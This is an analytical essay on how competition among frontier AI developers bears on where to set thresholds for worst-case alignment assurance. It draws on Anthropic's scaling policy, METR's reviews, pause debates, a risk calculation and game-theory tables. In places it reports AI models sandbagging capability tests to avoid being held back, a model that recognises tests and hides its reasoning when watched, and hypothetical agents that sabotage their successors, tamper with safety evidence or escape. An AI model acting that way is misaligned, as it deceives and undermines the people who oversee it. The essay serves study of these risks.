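# How competition between AI developers bears on where to set the threshold for worst-case alignment assurance

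## What the threshold is and why rivals matter to it

Alignment assurance is the evidence and argument a developer gives that an AI system will not act against its developers' or users' intentions in a catastrophic way. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend, and the worry is that a capable enough misaligned system could do irreversible harm. The developers discussed here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of others in the United States and China that build the most capable general-purpose systems. These systems write software, run experiments and increasingly help to build their successors.

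Developers mostly check an AI system's behaviour as they would any product's, by testing it and then monitoring it in use. At some level of capability that may no longer be enough, and a developer may need to show that its system would be safe even if it were trying to do harm. Where to set that threshold is partly a technical question, but competition also matters because other companies and countries carry on while a developer stops to gather stronger evidence.

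### Two kinds of assurance

An AI company might use its own AI agent, a system that works through long tasks by itself, to do research. The agent writes training code, launches experiments on the company's computers and summarises the results for the staff. It may also help write the tests used to judge whether its successor is safe. People read some of its output, but nowhere near all of it.

Typical-case assurance is based on how the agent behaves in tests and ordinary use. The company might run it through several thousand tasks, plant temptations in some of them (a password in an open file, a chance to alter a score), read the logs from a few months of real work, and count the lapses. If lapses are rare and mild, the company infers that they will stay that way. This is a good inference as long as the tests resemble real use and the agent doesn't behave differently because it is being tested.

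Worst-case assurance has to hold even if the system has harmful aims, recognises tests and tries to mislead its assessors. Here the company assumes, for the sake of argument, that the agent wants to corrupt its successor, and asks how far it would get. A clean record is weak evidence of safety, since a patient saboteur would have one too. The company needs evidence the agent could not have arranged, showing that it lacks the skill to sabotage code unnoticed, that it lacks permission to access the systems that matter, or that the monitoring catches sabotage when engineers play the saboteur. A lack of skill is hard to establish, because the agent could fail a capability test on purpose. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode on slowing down AI, notes that researchers have already caught models doing badly on purpose after inferring that a high score would keep them from deployment.

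Typical-case assurance relies on behaviour in tests, so it is weaker when a model can tell it is being tested. According to Rodriguez, researchers who tested OpenAI's model Astra before its release found that it could tell it was under test around half the time. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning in its chain of thought once it had information that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. These findings make Astra's good behaviour in the tests weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, though they don't show that it has harmful aims.

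The strength of the evidence from clean tests depends on both how often a deceptive system recognises a test and how often it misbehaves when it doesn't. Suppose an aligned system passes every test. A deceptive one recognises a test with probability *q* and then passes it; when it fails to recognise the test, it misbehaves with probability *m*. Its chance of passing is *r* = 1 − (1 − *q*)*m*, and each clean test multiplies the odds that the system is deceptive by *r*. To use invented numbers, if *q* is one half and *m* is 1, ten clean tests cut those odds about a thousandfold, so tests that fool the system only half the time would still be very informative. But a deceptive system has no reason to misbehave at every opportunity. If it misbehaves in only one in a hundred of the tests it fails to recognise, *r* is 0.995, and a hundred clean tests cut the odds by only about 40 per cent. The assessor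 therefore needs to know how cautious a deceptive system would be when unsure whether it is being tested, but such a system would hide this.

In practice developers mix the two kinds of assurance. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that the models it uses internally have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and is still unknown to the company. The grounds include experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones, which is largely typical-case reasoning. Anthropic is a good deal less confident about what would happen if that judgement were wrong, and considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would then stop a catastrophe. It also lists among the limitations that awareness of evaluations may be more common, and the models' covert capabilities stronger, than it believes.

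### Early or late, alone or together

The assurance threshold is the capability level at and above which a developer must have worst-case assurance before it continues development or deployment. The threshold can be set early, at a level where no one has yet demonstrated danger, or late, at a higher level where danger is near or evident.

If the threshold is set late, fewer systems have to wait, and those that do are the ones with a visible problem, but by then the dangerous system exists. Rodriguez makes this point about capability checkpoints in general, which are rules that require a company to prove it can control a model once the model shows some dangerous ability. Thieves could steal the model before the company has proved this, or the model might try to escape. Setting the threshold early avoids this problem but holds back systems that may have been harmless.

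Thresholds also differ in whom they bind. A developer keeps a unilateral threshold whatever its rivals do. It keeps a conditional threshold only while stated facts about its rivals hold, for instance that none of them is close behind. A common threshold binds all relevant developers through agreement, law or treaty. A capability level can be sensible for a common threshold but doubtful for a unilateral one, so a proposal that gives a level without specifying whom it binds is incomplete.

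### A published standard that rises with capability

The public document that comes closest to covering this is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. For several capability levels, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations for two of these levels deal with misalignment.

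Anthropic calls the less demanding of the two "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that organisations rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for independent work and subterfuge. The test is whether such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. The research agent is the near-term case Anthropic has in mind, since it could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety.

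At this level a developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. If the developer first has to make the argument when the risk is merely plausible, it may be "relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations", because the developer can argue that the agent is not good enough at sabotage to matter. As that claim becomes harder to defend, Anthropic expects the argument to draw on internal restrictions and code review, monitoring, capability assessments showing that the models cannot commit irreversible sabotage (which generally means sabotage that goes unnoticed), and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

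A worst-case safety argument is easy to make when a system is unable to do the harm, because such a system is safe whatever its goals. A developer that adopts an early threshold may therefore have little extra work to do at first. Meeting the threshold becomes harder when inability is no longer credible and the developer needs another argument that would hold even if the system were hostile.

The more demanding level is "automated R&D in key domains". R&D means research and development, and Anthropic for now considers only research on AI. A developer can reach this level in two ways. Its models could be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically. To meet this second test, the company must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at twice both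 the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. That is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

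Here the developer should argue that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. The kinds of evidence are the same as before, but the standard is higher. By this stage AI systems might do much of the research behind the risk assessment and might be skilled at deception. Anthropic therefore wants the analysis to take seriously the possibility that "much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems have manipulated it. For example, if the research agent wrote the test software and summarised the results, a careful assessor can't take the software or the summary at face value.

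The policy does not use the term "worst-case threshold", and its recommendation does not fully match worst-case assurance. A developer could meet the recommendation by showing that its model has no dangerous goals, provided that the evidence holds up against suspicion of tampering. Under a strict worst-case standard, the developer would instead assume that the model has dangerous goals and assess whether harm follows. Anthropic also says it cannot commit to following these industry recommendations unilaterally. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic does not appear to have replaced it by early December. However, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

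It is difficult to know when a system has reached such a level. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold in an earlier version of the policy, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. That version called for an affirmative case about misalignment once a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

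By the autumn the current threshold was also in dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, below the 2 that the policy requires, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

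On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing to the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In documentation dated a day earlier, the company said that in its view its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the documentation concerns a single model.

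The episode shows the risk of setting the threshold too late. Benchmark results trail the research that produced them, and Anthropic conceded in its filings that it had recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A threshold triggered by measured acceleration will therefore tend to take effect later than intended. The policy counts expected acceleration, which brings the threshold forward but makes the decision depend on forecasts. Anthropic keeps some of its forecasts confidential, partly because it fears that publishing them would help its competitors.

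### What waiting costs when others do not wait

Setting the threshold would be hard even if the world had only one AI developer. Each month of waiting would delay the benefits of a better system, and someone would have to weigh that loss against the chance of catastrophe. But no rival would advance the frontier while the developer waited.

When a developer has rivals, two lengths of time matter. The delay is how long development or deployment waits while the developer produces the required assurance. The lead is how long a rival would need to reach the developer's current capability. If the delay is much shorter than the lead, the developer loses money and some of its lead, but if the delay is longer, the developer may lose its position as the most capable, and the influence that comes with it, to a rival that did not wait.

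Nobody knows how long worst-case assurance would delay a developer. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on the safety measures future systems will need, and Rodriguez allows for problems that take six months or several years to fix. It is also unclear whether a rich company could shorten the delay by spending more. Anthropic is using both extra time and extra staff in a recent delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has put off the pre-training of its next model, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not far enough along by January. The extra time has helped the company repair over 18,000 security flaws in its own software and networks, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*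 reports that it is moving over 100 additional employees to safety work.

More people using AI tools find software flaws sooner. But researchers have no agreed method for determining whether a model has hidden aims, and another hundred engineers may not help much. AI systems could do more of that research, but then the evidence would come from the kind of system under suspicion.

Six weeks is also much shorter than the delays Rodriguez has in mind, though it is already a long time in this industry. Mathur reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A delay of several years would be longer than any of those leads.

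The leads may also shrink. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but calls that share uncertain. If a rival three months behind doubled its pace in the same way, it would close the gap in about six and a half weeks.

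Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the field must slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. He also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. These positions leave open what a careful company should do on its own when its evidence falls short and its competitors are a few months behind. Even if waiting is right for the world, it may not be right for one developer when others will not wait.

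## The argument that an early threshold adopted alone cedes the frontier

A developer that sets its assurance threshold early, and keeps it whatever its rivals do, will probably have to stop at some point while they carry on. The usual objection is that stopping would make the world less safe because it cedes the frontier to a less careful rival. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

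1. Developers cannot produce worst-case assurance on their present schedule, so a threshold that requires it means delay.
2. The delay is longer than the careful developer's lead.
3. Rivals will not wait.
4. Those rivals are less careful.
5. Who is at the frontier changes the outcome, because the leader does safety research on the most capable systems, influences policy and sets an example.
6. Nothing the developer gains by waiting outweighs what it loses.

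If all six premises hold, a developer acting alone should set its threshold late, or refuse to bind itself to one. The argument needs every premise. If assurance arrived on time, the threshold would cause no delay. If the lead outlasted the delay, or the rivals also waited, the careful developer would keep its lead. If the rivals were just as careful, losing the lead would be mostly a commercial loss. The argument doesn't count against a common threshold, because the rivals would have to wait too.

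Premises 2, 3 and 4 are about how long the leads are, whether rivals would wait and how careful those rivals are. The answers depend on the particular companies and countries, and they change as the race changes. Premises 1, 5 and 6 make more general claims about assurance, leadership and waiting, and none of these claims is secure.

### From the 2023 pause debate to Anthropic's policy

People first made this argument about pausing AI development in general. In 2023, campaigners called for a moratorium, and opponents replied that research would move to countries with looser rules. Others preferred responsible scaling policies (RSPs), under which a company stops only if its model becomes dangerous before the right protections are in place. An Anthropic researcher made that case in *RSPs are pauses done right*, arguing in part that the pause movement lacked a coherent policy. Holden Karnofsky,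 who worked with METR on the idea, hoped in *We're Not Ready* that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree on pausing under stated conditions. He also tentatively guessed that one kind of pause would be "a bad thing".

A company that makes such a promise may still end up stopping alone. In its 2023 introduction to the policies, which Karnofsky (2026) quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, METR warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones moved forward "as fast as they can".

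Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. The introduction to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, explains why the company dropped this commitment. It argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

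Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company felt that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted in Futurism). He also said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor). Anthropic's own wording is more cautious, claiming only that a lone pause "could" leave the world less safe and adding that the situation had not yet arisen.

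The argument then spread beyond one company's policy. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Calls for AI Pause as Industry Races Ahead* quotes them as saying that a pause by one lab is "achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less", because it would change the front-runner without starting a wider deliberation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports their fear that an uncoordinated slowdown would let the "least cautious" catch up. Lawfare also argues that one lab's pause would accomplish little, but says that stopping to investigate may be the responsible course for frontier developers as a group.

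More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework to control the pace of AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories accept that competitive pressure prevents any lab from slowing down alone, and American labs and policymakers fear that a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China.

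All these statements are about pauses or safety measures in general. Applying them to alignment assurance most affects the first premise, that the threshold causes delay.

### Whether assurance has to mean delay

Karnofsky gives the most direct support for this premise. Anthropic's leadership thought its models had a reasonable probability of reaching the next set of capability thresholds in the old policy within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching protections ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

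He was writing about protecting models from theft by state-backed attackers and stopping determined users from getting round the safeguards. Engineers know roughly what they would have to build for those problems. For misalignment, Karnofsky writes that both the size of the risk and how to reduce it are very uncertain, and that some of the main risks may not appear until systems are highly advanced. Researchers might reach a strong understanding, perhaps with the help of AI, or they might end up with only an educated guess. A developer that promises to wait for worst-case assurance therefore can't put an upper limit on the delay.

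The argument depends on the threshold delaying the developer that adopts it. This premise is weakest for an early threshold, because the developer can at first rely on its agent's inability to sabotage code unnoticed. The delay begins when the developer can no longer rely on that inability.

Suppose that capability levels run from 1 to 6, that a developer can show its system is incapable of harm up to level 3, and that nobody can demonstrate danger before level 6. A developer with its threshold at level 2 gets through levels 2 and 3 with little extra work and stops at 4. A developer with its threshold at level 6 passes levels 4 and 5 on typical-case evidence and stops at 6. Moving the threshold from level 4 down to level 2 therefore adds almost no work. The burden comes from requiring worst-case assurance at levels 4 and 5, where the developer can no longer show that its system is harmless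 and nobody can yet show that it is dangerous.

Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone", a period when a developer can't make a good case that the risk is low or convince others that it is high. His example is the risk that AI helps novices to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If alignment follows the same pattern, a developer could spend a long time at levels 4 and 5.

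An early threshold may also shorten the later delay by making the company start work sooner. Karnofsky credits the old policy with improving Anthropic's defences against users who try to trick its models into helping with weapons. This required many teams to cooperate, and they did so because there was a public goal. The goals for the next level were "daunting and abstract" and had no such effect. The company had to choose between long shots and small improvements. He concludes that a target works when it is ambitious but achievable. Some parts of worst-case assurance fit that description, such as restricting what an agent can access and measuring how often monitors catch staged sabotage. An early threshold is unlikely to speed up work on showing that a system has no hidden aims, because that goal does not fit the description.

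A developer that delays one activity can also continue others. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research while it holds back the pre-training of its next model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expects this research to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. A six-week pause may therefore shorten a developer's lead by less than six weeks. However, if the smaller experiments rely on the agent whose safety is in doubt, the developer has protected its lead by leaving that use of the agent outside its threshold.

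A threshold that is hard to meet can also distort the assessment that triggers it. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure inside Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, because declaring otherwise would have required the company to pause or slow down alone. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the same incentive and warns that it could give a misleading picture of the risk. Worst-case assurance is especially vulnerable to this incentive because the easiest way to satisfy the requirement is to judge that the model is not yet capable enough to do harm, in which case a unilateral threshold might produce neither delay nor assurance.

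### What leading does to a rival's risk

Even if the careful developer keeps its lead, a careless rival a few months behind may still reach the same capability and build the same dangerous system. The lead reduces the risk from the rival only if the leader uses its position to make the rival's system less likely to cause a catastrophe.

The leader might discover how to make such systems safe and publish the method, and the rival might then adopt it. This is in some tension with the premise that rivals are less careful. A careless rival may copy a method that is cheap or that improves its product, but it is least likely to copy one that is slow and expensive, and the argument starts from the claim that worst-case assurance is both.

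The leader's advantage in safety research is also a matter of degree. A developer that stops can still study its existing models. If it falls six months behind, its researchers work on systems six months less advanced than the best. That gap matters a great deal if the important problems appear only at the frontier, as Karnofsky thinks some may. Opponents of a pause argued similarly in 2023 that researchers confined to weaker models would learn less about aligning stronger ones. But losing the lead would hinder research much less on problems already visible in existing models, such as their ability to recognise tests.

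Influence over governments could do more, because a law binds even a careless rival. This works only if the leader asks for binding rules and the rules apply to the rival. Critics in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* doubt that Anthropic has used its influence well. One objects that the company treats the lack of political will as fixed, when its chief executive could help create that will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Amodei still rejects a pause, but he now proposes American legislation that would include limits on the pace of development. If Congress passed it, the rules would reduce the risk from American rivals much more directly than from Chinese ones.

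A leader can also build defences without the rival's cooperation. Amodei argues that well-directed AI systems will be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The clearest example so far is from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release, saying the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave access to about 40 organisations, and later to about 150. The next developer's model can't exploit the flaws that these organisations fixed in that time.

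The example supports the claim that leadership matters, at least for cyberattacks. It also shows that a lead becomes useful when a developer gives some of it up, as Anthropic did by holding back a product. A developer that never waits, for fear of losing its lead, gets much less protection from having one. Repairing software makes it harder for a rival's misaligned system to break into other computers, but it does not correct that system's aims.

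The remaining benefit is setting an example. Amodei believes that other companies copy good practices when those practices help a competitor recruit staff and win customers. How far they do so is uncertain. He says the effect is stronger for the leading company but concedes that it works to some extent for the others too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this concession against him. If a company can set an example from second or joint first place, then by waiting it loses the difference between a leader's influence and a close follower's, which may be small.

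### How leaders speed up their followers

Being ahead may also increase the danger from rivals. Amodei himself writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz goes further and argues that when Anthropic tries to lead on safety by leading on capability, it encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well.

A leading developer can help its rivals catch up without publishing its methods. When it releases a more capable system, rivals learn that such a system is possible, so they can stop exploring some alternatives and commit money to the approach that seems to have worked. Their investors become more willing to fund them. Staff who change employers bring knowledge with them. Nobody has measured how much time this saves a follower, and some of it would happen even if a less careful company were leading.

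Suppose the careful developer releases a system that a rival would otherwise have needed six months to match. If the release helps the rival match it in four, the careful developer loses two months of its lead. It can still do some good in the remaining four months, but if it can't use them, the rival's dangerous system arrives two months earlier with no benefit in return. Any estimate of the benefits of leadership has to subtract this effect.

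The value of a careful leader also depends on how hard alignment is. A participant in the discussion of *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that nobody gains much from having Anthropic in the lead. On this view, if sufficiently capable AI can solve alignment, whichever developer leads will solve it, since even a bad actor wants to keep control of its own system. If alignment is extremely hard, the participant argues, the result is disaster whichever company leads.

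The argument leaves out the possibility that alignment is moderately hard, so that careless developers fail and careful ones succeed. It would then matter a lot who leads. Amodei's strategy rests on something like this, because he believes that developers and governments can make the risks very small through their choices. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and considers Anthropic's own standard of care "woefully inadequate". Nobody knows how wide this middle range of difficulty is. The case for staying ahead depends on it being wide and on the careful developer being careful enough to succeed.

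### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers can show how much leadership would have to achieve. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 5 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe without worst-case assurance and a 1 per cent risk with it, while a rival's system has a 10 per cent risk. Suppose also that both developers eventually build their systems and that the risks are independent.

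Let *k* be the share of the rival's risk that remains while the careful developer leads. If *k* is 0, the careful developer's leadership removes the rival's risk completely, and if *k* is 1, it makes no difference. Let *q* be the chance that waiting does not lose the lead. (This is a different *q* from the chance that a system recognises a test.)

If the careful developer proceeds without worst-case assurance, it keeps the lead. The world avoids catastrophe only if both systems turn out to be safe, so the total risk is

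1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.10*k*) = 0.05 + 0.095*k*.

If it waits and still keeps the lead, the total risk is

1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.10*k*) = 0.01 + 0.099*k*.

If it waits and loses the lead, the rival's full risk applies:

1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.109.

Weighting the two outcomes of waiting by *q* and 1 − *q* gives a total risk from waiting of

0.109 − 0.099*q*(1 − *k*).

If leadership removes all the rival's risk (*k* = 0), the total risk is 0.05 if the careful developer proceeds and 0.109 − 0.099*q* if it waits. Waiting is better only if *q* exceeds about 0.60, so the developer needs to be fairly confident that it can wait without being overtaken.

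If being in the lead does not reduce the rival's risk (*k* = 1), proceeding carries a total risk of 14.5 per cent and waiting carries 10.9 per cent, whether or not the developer keeps its lead. Waiting is therefore better at any *q*.

If waiting is certain to lose the lead (*q* = 0), proceeding is better only when 0.05 + 0.095*k* is less than 0.109, which requires *k* to be below about 0.62. Even in this worst case for waiting, leadership has to remove at least 38 per cent of the rival's risk to justify proceeding.

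| Share of rival's risk that remains (*k*) | Total risk if the developer proceeds | If it waits and keeps the lead | If it waits and loses the lead | When waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 10.9% | *q* above 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 7.4% | 3.5% | 10.9% | *q* above 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 9.8% | 6.0% | 10.9% | *q* above 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 12.1% | 8.4% | 10.9% | at any *q* |
| 1 | 14.5% | 10.9% | 10.9% | at any *q* |

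The result is simpler to see if we ignore the small chance that both systems fail. Waiting removes 4 percentage points of the developer's own risk, but the developer may lose the lead and with it the chance to reduce the rival's risk. The expected loss is 10 points × (1 − *k*) × (1 − *q*), where 1 − *q* is the chance of losing the lead. If leadership halves the rival's risk and waiting has an even chance of losing the lead, the expected loss is 2.5 points and the developer should wait. Proceeding is better only if leading would greatly reduce the rival's risk and waiting carries a large chance of being overtaken.

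Different numbers can strengthen the case against an early threshold. Suppose the developer's present system is much less dangerous, with a risk of 0.5 per cent without worst-case assurance and 0.1 per cent with it. Suppose also that if the developer loses the lead now, it will still be behind when the rival builds its 10 per cent system. With *k* at one half, waiting now reduces the total risk only if *q* exceeds about 0.92. An 8 per cent chance of losing the lead is enough to cancel the benefit, because the present risk is small and a developer that loses the lead also loses influence over the much larger later risk.

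This is the best version of the argument, but it depends on a long delay at a low capability level. If the developer can show that its system is incapable of serious sabotage, the delay should be short and *q* close to 1. A developer that falls behind early also has more time to catch up before the most dangerous systems arrive. The argument is strongest when the system is not yet very dangerous but the developer can no longer show that it is incapable of harm.

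The assumption of independent risks favours waiting. Developers use similar methods, so their systems may fail for similar reasons. In the extreme case, the careful developer's system fails only when the rival's would too, and the total risk is simply the larger of the two developers' risks. If waiting is certain to lose the lead, that total is 10 per cent. Proceeding gives the larger of 5 per cent and 10*k* per cent, which is lower whenever *k* is below 1. Any reduction in the rival's risk is then enough to justify proceeding, whereas a 38 per cent reduction is needed if the risks are independent.

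*k* could also be greater than 1 if leaders speed up their followers enough. At *k* = 1.2, proceeding would give a total risk of 16.4 per cent. Waiting would give 12.9 per cent if the developer kept its lead and 10.9 per cent if it lost it, so losing the lead would lower the risk.

The model also assumes that the careful developer still finishes its safety work after the rival has overtaken it. A company losing customers might cut that work short, and waiting would then achieve less than the model suggests.

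### What else waiting might gain

The calculation counts only one benefit of waiting, a safer system. A company that gives up a lot to stop work also shows governments and the public that it takes the danger seriously. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* proposes that the company stop improving its models for three months, put all its resources into safety and let outsiders verify this. When Anthropic held back Mythos, the post notes, the head of Germany's federal office for information security responded by calling for a national AI safety institute, which the post's author had not expected so soon.

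Karnofsky is sceptical because of the grey zone, where a developer can't show that the risk is low but can't persuade others that it is high. He expects most people to think that a developer that stops there is crying wolf. Several participants in the discussion of the proposed pause make the related point that Anthropic's concern about Mythos was specific, that outsiders could understand it, and that later events seemed to bear it out. One of them thinks that pausing over vague concerns and then restarting without much progress would send a weaker signal, and that a pause would have a better chance later, when more researchers at more companies are worried.

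This objection is especially strong for alignment assurance, because a developer can fail to obtain worst-case assurance without finding anything wrong. "We could not prove that our model is safe" is a weak warning. The developer could strengthen it by publishing details, such as the proportion of staged sabotage attempts that its monitors missed, so that other companies could run the same tests on their own systems. But an early threshold will often take effect before the developer has anything so striking to publish, and is less likely than a late one to come with a frightening demonstration.

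Even so, Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could become the best option as a way to "sound the alarm", depending on the evidence and the political situation at the time, but he opposes promising one in advance. His position doesn't support premise 6 as a general rule, because he thinks waiting alone would be a mistake in present conditions but might not be in others.

The loss can also be smaller than the premise implies. A developer with a four-month lead that waits three months can resume with a smaller lead. One commenter describes a unilateral pause as a move that a company can make only once and cannot reverse, which may be true of an indefinite pause. The developer cedes the frontier only if it has promised to keep waiting however long assurance takes.

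### "Someone worse would do it"

Some critics reject the approach taken so far, which is to compare the total risk of each choice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then left the industry, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* concludes that, given the dangers Anthropic acknowledges, a unilateral pause is the only morally correct choice.

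Such views rest on the familiar principle that people are responsible for the harm they do, even if someone else would have done worse. A builder who uses weak steel because the next bidder would have used weaker is still responsible if the building collapses. Similarly, a rival's willingness to impose a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is a reason to restrain the rival, but a developer that imposes a 5 per cent risk on people who have not agreed to it still wrongs them.

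There is a serious case for proceeding, because the people exposed to the risk would prefer the option that lowers it. Suppose that leading would remove all the rival's risk and that waiting would certainly lose the lead. The total risk would then be 5 per cent if the developer proceeded and 10.9 per cent if it waited. A developer that refused to proceed would avoid doing wrong itself but leave everyone else facing more than twice the danger. With so many lives at stake, that difference seems to matter.

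But this reply works only if the careful developer's act replaces the worse one. Only one builder can win a contract, whereas two AI companies can each build a dangerous system. If the rival goes ahead anyway and the careful developer's lead doesn't change the rival's risk, the careful developer raises the total risk from 10 per cent to 14.5 per cent by building too.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy allows a form of the excuse under the name "marginal risk analysis". Marginal risk is the risk one developer's system adds to the risk other developers' systems already pose. Anthropic describes the analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

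Marginal-risk reasoning suits misuse better than misalignment. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, withholding one more model makes little difference. But each misaligned system adds a separate chance of disaster, except to the extent that it would fail in the same circumstances as the others. A developer therefore can't justify weak alignment assurance by pointing to dangerous rival systems unless it shows that its own system prevents harm from them or that their failures largely overlap.

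Almost any developer can also make this excuse. In Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, Favaro and Clark called for a way to coordinate a pause. A commenter discussing the essay observes that Anthropic can believe in a substantial risk of disaster and still justify its behaviour, just by assuming that it has better alignment techniques than its competitors and cares more about alignment. The commenter thinks Anthropic currently has good reasons to believe this. Other developers can persuade themselves of the same thing, and if each one does, they all proceed.

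Commercial interest makes it easier for a developer to believe that its own leadership is good for the world. The Fudan analysis notes that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026, published its call for a coordinated pause on 4 June and released two new models on 9 June. The company judging whether its leadership is good for the world therefore has a large financial stake in the answer. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a company could sincerely want everyone to stop while thinking it pointless to stop alone.

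Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the total risk. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and an account of what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. External reviewers may criticise the company's reasoning in public, but the policy gives them no power to stop a model.

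## What models of races say about safety standards

The argument that a developer that waits alone cedes the frontier depends on what its rivals want as well as how fast they are. Game theorists study such situations by ranking the outcomes for each player and working out how each would respond to the other. Some economists and philosophers have built more detailed models of technology races, with numbers for capability, danger and the size of a lead. Nearly all this work concerns safety or pauses in general. For alignment assurance, "waiting" means that a developer stops at its assurance threshold until it has worst-case assurance, and "racing" means that it goes ahead on typical-case evidence.

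### Three games

In the tables, the first number in each cell is the careful developer's payoff and the second is the rival's. Each player's payoffs range from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer prefers to race whatever the other does.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

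If the rival waits, the developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 1 by waiting. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2. A developer that adopts a threshold alone and waits gets 1, while its rival gets 4. A common threshold that made both wait would give each of them 3.

In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. In a race modeled this way, each developer will wait if it is sure that the other will.

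| Stag hunt | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Developer races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

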